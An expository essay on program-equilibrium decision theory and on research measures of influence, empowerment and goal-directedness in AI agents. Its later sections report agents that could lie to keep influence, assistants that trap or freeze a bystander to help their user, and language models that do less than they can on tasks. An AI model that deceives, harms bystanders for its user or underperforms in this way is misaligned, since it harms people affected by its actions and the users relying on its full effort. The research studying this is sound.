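| PrudentBot | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The check against DefectBot needs slightly stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes this check in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

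PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent would play against a defector, even though that game isn't taking place. Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs that decide by provability in this way, none that considers only how its opponent treats it can cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. The opponent cooperates in both cases, and only how it would play against a defector distinguishes FairBot from CooperateBot.

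### Neither run causes the other

Suppose two FairBots have exchanged code and are running on separate machines. If an engineer overrides FairBot 1's output at the last moment so that it defects, FairBot 2 still finds its proof and cooperates. FairBot 1's output therefore has no causal influence on FairBot 2's, or vice versa. The machines don't share a proof either, because each finds its own.

The code does have causal influence, through an ordinary physical chain from one file to the other program's choice. If the engineer replaces FairBot 1 with DefectBot before the exchange, FairBot 2 reads the new code and defects. The contrast is the same as that between telling a mouse about new cheese odds and moving the cheese after the mouse has settled into its routine.

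Identical twins that can't read each other's code lack even this connection. The table assumes that the twins follow functional decision theory and that nobody tells either twin about a change to the other.

| What the engineer changes | Twins that can't read each other | FairBots that read each other's code |
|---|---|---|
| One program's output, at the last moment | the other cooperates | the other cooperates |
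| One program's code, before any exchange, to "always defect" | the other cooperates | the other defects |
| The original, before anyone copies it, to "always defect" | both defect | both defect |

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant gives two FairBots as one example of an apparent loop. He hopes to remove the loop by placing an abstract proof of cooperation before both programs run.

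### Controlling a program that takes no input

FairBot's rule works only for the prisoner's dilemma. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, describes a more general agent, building on an algorithm by Slepnev. The agent's whole situation is a program called world(). For Newcomb's problem, with output 1 for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both, the program is:

```
world():
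    closed = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return closed + extra
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction, and the second is the actual choice. Nothing enters the program from outside, so its code already determines its output. The agent's code determines the agent's output too. It seems odd to talk about control here, but the agent doesn't yet know either output. It can still look for proofs about how they are related, and it finds these two statements:

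- agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000

The agent compares the results in the two statements and outputs 1, so world() returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls such a pair a "moral argument" for an action. The statement about output 2 is vacuously true, because its "if" part is false, but the agent needed it to make the comparison.

In another version, the predictor uses a program agent2(), which always gives the same output as agent() but has different code. Someone who looked only for copies of the agent's code would treat the prediction as fixed and conclude that taking both boxes is better. An agent that can prove the two outputs are equal derives the same pair of statements as before. Nesov concludes that an agent should work out for itself what depends on its decision, because a problem's description may list only some of the connections. He calls this "ambient control",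 since the agent affects the result through every place where something can be inferred from its decision.

For the twins, the agent would prove that cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000, so it would cooperate. Unlike the outcome pump, this requires no time travel, because the agent acts on what it can prove before it chooses.

### False promises about actions not taken

A statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent could prove that it won't output 1, it could therefore prove that outputting 1 would lead to any result at all. Such *spurious proofs* could make it choose badly.

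In the worst case, a spurious proof makes itself correct. Suppose that the agent facing Newcomb's problem first checks whether it can prove this statement, S:

(agent() = 1 → world() = 0) and (agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000)

If the agent finds a proof of S, it outputs 2, because 1,000 is more than 0. The world program then returns 1,000, so the second half of S is true. The first half is also true, because the agent doesn't output 1. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, which also allows two FairBots to cooperate, S is therefore provable. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

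A proof that overstates an action's payoff can't make itself true in this way. If the agent proved that taking both boxes yields ten million dollars, it would take both, get $1,000 and make the statement false, so no such proof exists if the axioms are sound. In the comments on Nesov's post, Will Sawin uses a similar argument to show that the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, unless it has no time left to reason further. If it proved that it would output 1, it could also prove that output 2 leads to an enormous payoff, and it would then output 2.

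Nesov originally argued that contradictory results for one action wouldn't normally be provable. In 2012, when a reader asked why not, he described a remedy sometimes called the *chicken rule*: if the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. No sound set of axioms can then prove that the agent won't take it.

This rule blocks the bad proof of S if the agent applies it before anything else. From the code of world(), PA can prove that output 1 yields 1,000,000. If PA could also prove S, it could prove that output 1 yields both 0 and 1,000,000, and therefore that the agent won't output 1. The rule would then make the agent output 1, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore can't prove S, and the agent can go on to find the genuine argument for taking only the closed box.

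The online essay *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* gives a similar answer to the worry that a proof about someone's behaviour takes the decision away from them. Someone else's proof is the reason for a person's behaviour only if the person defers to such proofs. A person disposed to ignore such proofs controls which proofs about their behaviour can exist.

The chicken rule doesn't make the method practical. Sawin considers the most pressing question to be how to handle worlds too complicated for proofs to be found in a reasonable time. Nesov's agent and FairBot are both built to use proofs about other programs. For two arbitrary programs, neither of which contains the other, it is much less clear what it would mean for one's behaviour to influence the other's. Subjunctive dependence covers two programs that compute the same function, but FairBot and PrudentBot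 compute different functions and still cooperate because of what each can prove about the other.

### Whether control requires causation

A causal theorist can accept every proof above and still deny that the agent controls the prediction. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, illustrates this with two boxes that contain equal amounts of money. Both contain $100 if an accurate predictor expected the chooser to take the left box, and $10 if it expected the right. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. A friend who could see into the boxes would consider that a waste, whichever amount they contained, because the right box has the same amount and is free.

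According to Gallow, people who favour the left box confuse control over what they believe with control over what is true. Leaning towards the left box gives the chooser reason to expect $100 but doesn't put any money in. Lewis called this kind of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news".

A functional theorist also prefers the left box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the chooser's decision procedure. Someone who reliably pays $50 for the left box ends up with $50, while someone who takes the right box to avoid the fee ends up with $10. Causal theorists accept these figures, but they hold the contents of the boxes fixed and ask what a different choice would have earned, whereas the functional theorist also lets the prediction vary. They disagree about which comparison should guide a choice.

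Yudkowsky and Soares argue that holding predictions fixed can lead to large losses. In one of their examples, Death will come for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, having perfectly predicted which city he will choose. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. It would give him an even chance of surviving, which he values at $1,000,000. A causal theorist turns the coin down because he treats Death's location as independent of his own choice. At least one of the cities then seems to offer an even chance of survival for free, even though he knows that, without the coin, Death will meet him wherever he goes.

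Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that functional theorists imagine impossible powers. A deterministic agent can physically take only one action, so a causal theorist who compares its options also has to imagine something that can't happen. They argue that any principled objection to controlling a function's output would apply equally to controlling a deterministic agent's physical act.

That reply overlooks a difference in what an engineer can test. An engineer can run the experiment that the causal theorist's question describes, by overriding one machine's output and seeing what changes. The engineer can also replace the program, but can't make the same function return a different output for the same input. No intervention on a single machine can therefore confirm the kind of control that the functional theory describes, though this doesn't show that the functional theorist gives worse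 advice.

### Whether deterministic programs are correlated

Jonathan Richens, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raises a different problem in online comments about causal models. Many people describe the twins' choices as correlated, but in the statistical sense they aren't. If both programs are certain to cooperate, then

P(both cooperate) = 1 = P(first cooperates) × P(second cooperates)

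This is the definition of statistical independence. The outputs can be correlated only if they vary from run to run. Richens suggests the example of two programs that read out the same random string of bits. Their outputs are correlated, but only because someone tossed a coin for each bit and gave both programs the result. The coin tosses are a common cause, so an ordinary causal model can represent the example.

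The calculators suggest a reply. Someone who hasn't yet added 6288 and 1048 is uncertain about the answer, although arithmetic allows only one. Likewise, someone who hasn't worked out what the twins' program does might give probability 1/2 to each output. If this person knows that the two copies are identical, then

P(both cooperate) = 1/2, but P(first cooperates) × P(second cooperates) = 1/4

Anyone who saw one output would then know the other. Running the programs again wouldn't reveal this correlation, because it comes from *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Functional decision theory explicitly requires a model that assigns probabilities to such conclusions, including the value of 6288 + 1048.

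Richens is therefore right about the frequencies, but a decision theory can use a reasoner's uncertainty instead of frequencies. This reply doesn't establish control, since a person who reads one calculator learns what the other shows without controlling either of them. An agent that is deciding differs from that person because its reasoning settles the fact it is uncertain about. Functional theorists have to rely on this difference to go from correlation to control.

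Copying also gives the twins' choices a common cause of the kind Richens wants. If both twins are copied from one file, a causal model can include that file, and changing it before the copying changes both choices. But if two people write FairBots independently, there may be no common file. The programs cooperate because a certain proof exists, and no physical intervention can change whether it exists.

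### The three tests

Overriding one twin's "cooperate" with "defect" raises that twin's payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 and cuts the other twin's from $1,000,000 to $0. Each physical copy therefore causally influences both payoffs, but not the other copy's choice.

One test for consequence-dependence is to change the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays each program only $500 while mutual defection still pays $1,000, and to give both programs the new payoffs before they choose. Nesov's agents and twins that use functional decision theory will switch to defecting. Two FairBots will keep cooperating, because their rule doesn't depend on payoffs. FairBot responds to its opponent's code, much as the valve in Jones's garden responds to rain, but not to what its own choice achieves. Someone who chose FairBot for its payoffs would replace it after the change. PrudentBot comes closer to consequence-dependence,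 since it checks whether the opponent would punish a defector, but it ignores the payoffs too.

The outcome shift depends on which program a baseline replaces, and when. If DefectBot replaces one FairBot before the programs exchange code, the other FairBot defects, so the original FairBot raises the other's chance of cooperating from 0 to 1. If DefectBot replaces only one of the twins, the other still cooperates, so the shift is 0. If DefectBot replaces the file both twins come from, the shift is 1.

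If PA proves only truths, FairBot can also force the event that it doesn't cooperate while its opponent defects. DefectBot can force the same event without using proofs. Neither can force mutual cooperation, because the opponent might always defect.

One physical copy of a twin therefore doesn't steer the other's choice, since nothing done to that copy alone changes what the other does. The rule that both copies run steers towards mutual cooperation in the working sense, because it would give a different output if cooperation had worse results, and because mutual cooperation is more likely than if both copies ran a rule that always defects. If the copies come from one file, this claim doesn't require acausal control, because an engineer can test it by changing the file. The same applies in Newcomb's problem if someone changes how the player reasons before the predictor studies the player.

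The case is even stronger for Nesov's agents that read each other's code, because their choices respond to the payoffs and each agent's code can affect the other's choice through ordinary causes. Such an agent can steer its opponent towards cooperation by having code that the opponent can prove the right things about, even though the agent actually runs too late to affect the opponent.

The hardest case is two programs written independently in places that have never been in contact. If both use the same rule, their choices still match, but changing the rule in one program does not change the other, and they share no file that someone could edit to change both. Functional decision theorists can still recommend cooperating. However, no experiment on either program would show that it influences the other, so the claim that it does depends entirely on the account of logical dependence that Yudkowsky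 and Soares say is missing.

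## Learning agents in a shared game: measuring influence and goals

FairBot can find proofs about its opponent because both programs are short and follow explicit rules. Such proofs are rarely possible for trained neural networks, so researchers have to use a network's behaviour or internal activity to estimate whether it influences another network or pursues a goal.

### Rewarding influence

In an early attempt, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) made influence part of the training reward. They trained groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the supply. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, which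 gives every agent an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to the others.

The agents' reward was a weighted sum of the reward from the game and a score for influencing other agents. If agent k has just taken action a, its influence on agent j is

influence = Σ P(b | a) × log(P(b | a) / P̄(b))

The sum runs over j's possible actions b. P(b | a) is the probability that j does b after k does a, and P̄(b) is the average of that probability over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If there are several other agents, k gets the sum of its scores for each of them.

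Suppose one mouse steps left or right equally often, and a second mouse copies the step 90% of the time. The second mouse steps left and right equally often on average, so the first mouse's influence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Logarithms in this section are natural, so the maximum with two equally likely steps is log 2, or 0.69. If the first mouse always stepped left, its score would be 0, because the second mouse's average probabilities would equal its probabilities after a left step. The first mouse would still have causal influence, since an experimenter who made it step right would change what the second mouse does. The score is also higher for rare actions. If the first mouse steps left 90% of the time, a left step scores 0.025 and a right step scores 1.24.

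Jaques and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, agents influenced others through visible actions, and the training program looked up the other agents' policies to calculate the score. In the second, agents influenced others through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and calculated its own influence from those predictions. The table shows the total reward each group collected from the game.

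| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method, which penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All six influence results are better than those from standard training, and three are better than those from the earlier method, which needs agents to see one another's rewards. Agents that saw others' actions but got no influence reward did worse than agents that got one, so the extra information doesn't explain the gain. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer harvester inflates the group's total.

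One influential agent in Cleanup stood still unless it was going for an apple, so agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from its movement that apples had appeared. Messages also seem to have influenced agents by giving them useful information. Listeners' actions earned reward only from the game, so listeners had no reason to react to useless messages. Across 100 training set-ups, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to collect more reward (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Jaques and colleagues warn that the usefulness of messages may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since an agent that will never meet a listener again can lie without losing future influence.

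### Influence without a preferred outcome

A high influence score doesn't show that an agent wants any particular outcome, because the formula doesn't measure whether the other agent's actions are good for anyone. If the second mouse always fled from the first, the score would be just as high as if it always followed. A traffic light that switched at random between red and green would also get the maximum score, 0.69, if every driver obeyed it.

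Part of the target for the agents in the apple games was influence itself. Jaques and colleagues also built a small world in which one agent is trapped in a box while another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. The free agent never opened the box under standard training, but did so in 88% of runs with the influence reward. That reward came from the change in the other agent's behaviour, so the open box was not itself the goal, just as a green lawn isn't Jones's goal when all he wants is the hiss of the spray. If the trapped agent had reacted more strongly to someone shaking the box than to someone opening it, the same reward would have favoured shaking. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might gain influence in uncooperative ways.

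### Empowerment and plasticity

The average of the influence score over k's actions is the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The same quantity appears in *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later observation)

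I stands for mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which here runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to the agent's observations.

The mouse on ice lands on its chosen side with probability 0.75. If it observes where it lands, its empowerment is 0.13. It would be 0.69 on a firm floor, and 0 on ice so slippery that the mouse lands on either side at random. If the mouse slipped to the wrong side 75% of the time, its empowerment would again be 0.13, because it could reach the side it wanted just as reliably by choosing the other one. The clockwork mouse that always goes right has the same empowerment as the mouse that looks for cheese, because empowerment is a maximum over everything a mouse could do, regardless of what it actually does.

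In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead use *effective* empowerment, the mutual information under the agent's actual policy, averaged over the situations it meets. They propose it as a proxy for capability, arguing that an agent with more of it would earn more on average if rewards were spread evenly over possible results. Effective empowerment is no better as a test of purpose. If the cheese never moves, a mouse that knows where it is and always goes there scores 0, the same as the clockwork mouse, because neither varies its action.

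Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure the flow in the other direction. An agent's *plasticity* is how much its observations influence its actions. If the agent acts first and then observes, and so on in turn, the two flows over n steps are

- plasticity: the sum over steps i of I(earlier observations; action i | earlier actions)
- empowerment: the sum over steps i of I(actions up to i; observation i | earlier observations)

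Conditioning on earlier steps separates the agent's effect on the world from the world's effect on the agent. If the world is another agent, each agent's actions are the other's observations. In a poker game, Alice's empowerment over Bob therefore equals Bob's plasticity towards Alice. If Bob ignores everything Alice does, her empowerment over him is 0, regardless of how many chips she has.

The two sums add up to all the information that the actions and observations share. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the total is at most 0.69 per step, so an agent can't maximize both sums at once. Abel and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so a mouse there has a lot to react to but no control. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light,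 so the mouse learns nothing new from what it sees.

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. They show that an agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its observations could not have been different. Agents and environments are interchangeable in their formulas, so an agent that follows a deterministic rule has zero empowerment if one considers only that rule. A thermostat would then fail the test, as would any perfectly predictable planner. The thermostat passes if one uses *potential* empowerment, which allows other rules to control the heater. But a thermostat whose heater now cools the room also passes, and the condition does not require it to detect the change.

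### Helping one person at another's expense

Because empowerment doesn't require knowing what people want, some researchers train assistants to increase it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how such assistants affect other people nearby. They placed an assistant, a user and a bystander on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked to goals that moved whenever someone reached them. The assistant's training depended only on the user.

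Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, which here acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant and compared two training objectives. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
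|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that freezing removes. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

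The bystander lost control in different ways. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed that corner. This looks like a side effect, since nothing in the training favoured a trapped bystander. Freezing the bystander is probably closer to a means, because an assistant would have had no reason to learn it unless it helped the user. Measuring the loss of empowerment doesn't distinguish the two cases.

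The rates also depend on the baseline, as with the heating controllers. A random assistant moves boxes too, so using one as the baseline is different from leaving its square empty. Yang and colleagues hold the bystander's policy fixed, which corresponds to freezing controller B's setting, and leave the study of adaptive bystanders to later work. In a preliminary experiment, they trained assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected less reward.

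### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure purpose instead of power. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. To calculate it, they first need to know how something that pursues the utility function would behave, without assuming that it always succeeds. For each level of average utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

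P(action) proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β is a measure of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log P(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives weights of exp(0.69) = 2 for going towards the cheese and exp(−0.69) = 1/2 for going away. These normalise to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because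 β can be negative.

Rescaling the utilities doesn't change MEG, unlike several scores for optimisation power. A system that can't affect a utility function always scores 0 for it, so this kind of purpose requires some causal influence. If the system's possible goals are unknown, one can search for the utility function that gives the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent must cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The best policy's MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of purpose. When they searched over utility functions, the score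 stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behaviour better.

MEG can't distinguish Jones from the rain-sensor valve, because it depends only on the policy and the garden, which are the same for both. On dry days, a preference for green grass predicts "on" perfectly, and on rainy days it predicts nothing, since the grass will be green anyway. Both therefore score half of 0.69, or 0.35. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not hold when conditions change, and suggest calculating it after interventions too, as in the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. MEG improves on that test by giving degrees instead of a yes or no and by not requiring anyone to label some variables as mechanisms.

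Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) still requires someone to choose the variables. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the real target isn't among the variables, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical in large environments.

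### Tests on language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by dividing the model's gain over random behaviour by the gain it could have made with full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

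The researchers use a model's performance on subtasks to estimate what it could achieve on the full task. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure the blocks as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. The researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's 18 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

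Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from early 2025 or before, all now well behind the best, on four tasks of this kind. Most did not use their full abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks and roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much less than it could have.

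A low score may reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The score also depends on the assumption that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If that is false, the estimate of what the model could achieve is too low and its goal-directedness looks too high.

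In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

One comparison comes close to an adaptation test. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way, but picked it up in only 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Its behaviour therefore depended mostly on whether the key was useful, but not entirely, since 75% of its wrong moves on the grids without a door were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the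 time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its move, the reconstruction was right for about 75% of squares and usually put the goal near its true position. The researchers treated this approximate map as the model's beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Such moves resemble those of the mouse that an experimenter misled about the cheese. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the wrong moves would be right on a random map, since one or two of the four possible moves are often right on any map. When the researchers altered the activity in single layers, the model's moves didn't change, so they haven't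 yet shown that the map causes the moves.

### One mouse, several measures

The measures give different results even for a single mouse. Suppose it sees which side the cheese is on, chooses that side 80% of the time and lands on its chosen side 75% of the time. A second mouse can't see the cheese and copies the first one's choice 90% of the time. The last column uses Everitt and colleagues' ratio, with the ice as the limit on what the mouse can achieve.

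| Change | Chance of cheese | Influence on the second mouse | Empowerment over position | MEG for cheese | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| The floor is firm | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| The mouse always chooses the cheese's side | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1 |
| The second mouse stops watching | 0.65 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
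| A cat carries the first mouse to a random side | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Empowerment rises with power, while MEG and the share of achievable gain rise with purpose. The chance of getting the cheese rises with both, so we can't tell from success alone which one an agent has more of. MEG is positive only if the mouse has some influence over where it lands, but the amount of influence makes no difference here. MEG stays at 0.19 as the ice gets more slippery, then drops to 0 when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands.

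Other agents can change all of these numbers even if the mouse stays the same, and the example of the two heating controllers shows when this happens. Suppose A can set its heater to any whole number from 0 to 5. If B's cooler stays at 5, A can produce six different temperatures, so its empowerment is log 6, or 1.79. If B readjusts, A can produce only 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and its empowerment falls to log 3, or 1.10. A's MEG for getting close to 25 degrees is 1.79 in both cases, because full power is still the single best setting and A always chooses it. But if A's heater only goes up to 3, its MEG is log 4, or 1.39, when B's cooler stays at 5, and 0 when B readjusts, because B then cancels every setting. A runs at full power in both cases, so an agent can have an MEG of 0 because a rival has made its efforts useless, even though it is still trying.

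Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with measuring goals from either behaviour or a model's internal states, and suggest treating goal-directedness as something that emerges from several interacting agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also looks beyond single agents to systems of AI agents, people and their surroundings. It bases *functional agency* on the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. Functional agency concerns what a system does, regardless of whether it has experiences, and can come in degrees, since some systems adapt to more kinds of change than others. But adaptation can't be the whole test for a group. If someone told A and B that the heater now cools the room, A would switch it off and B would adjust. The pair's joint behaviour would change even though the pair has no target temperature of its own.
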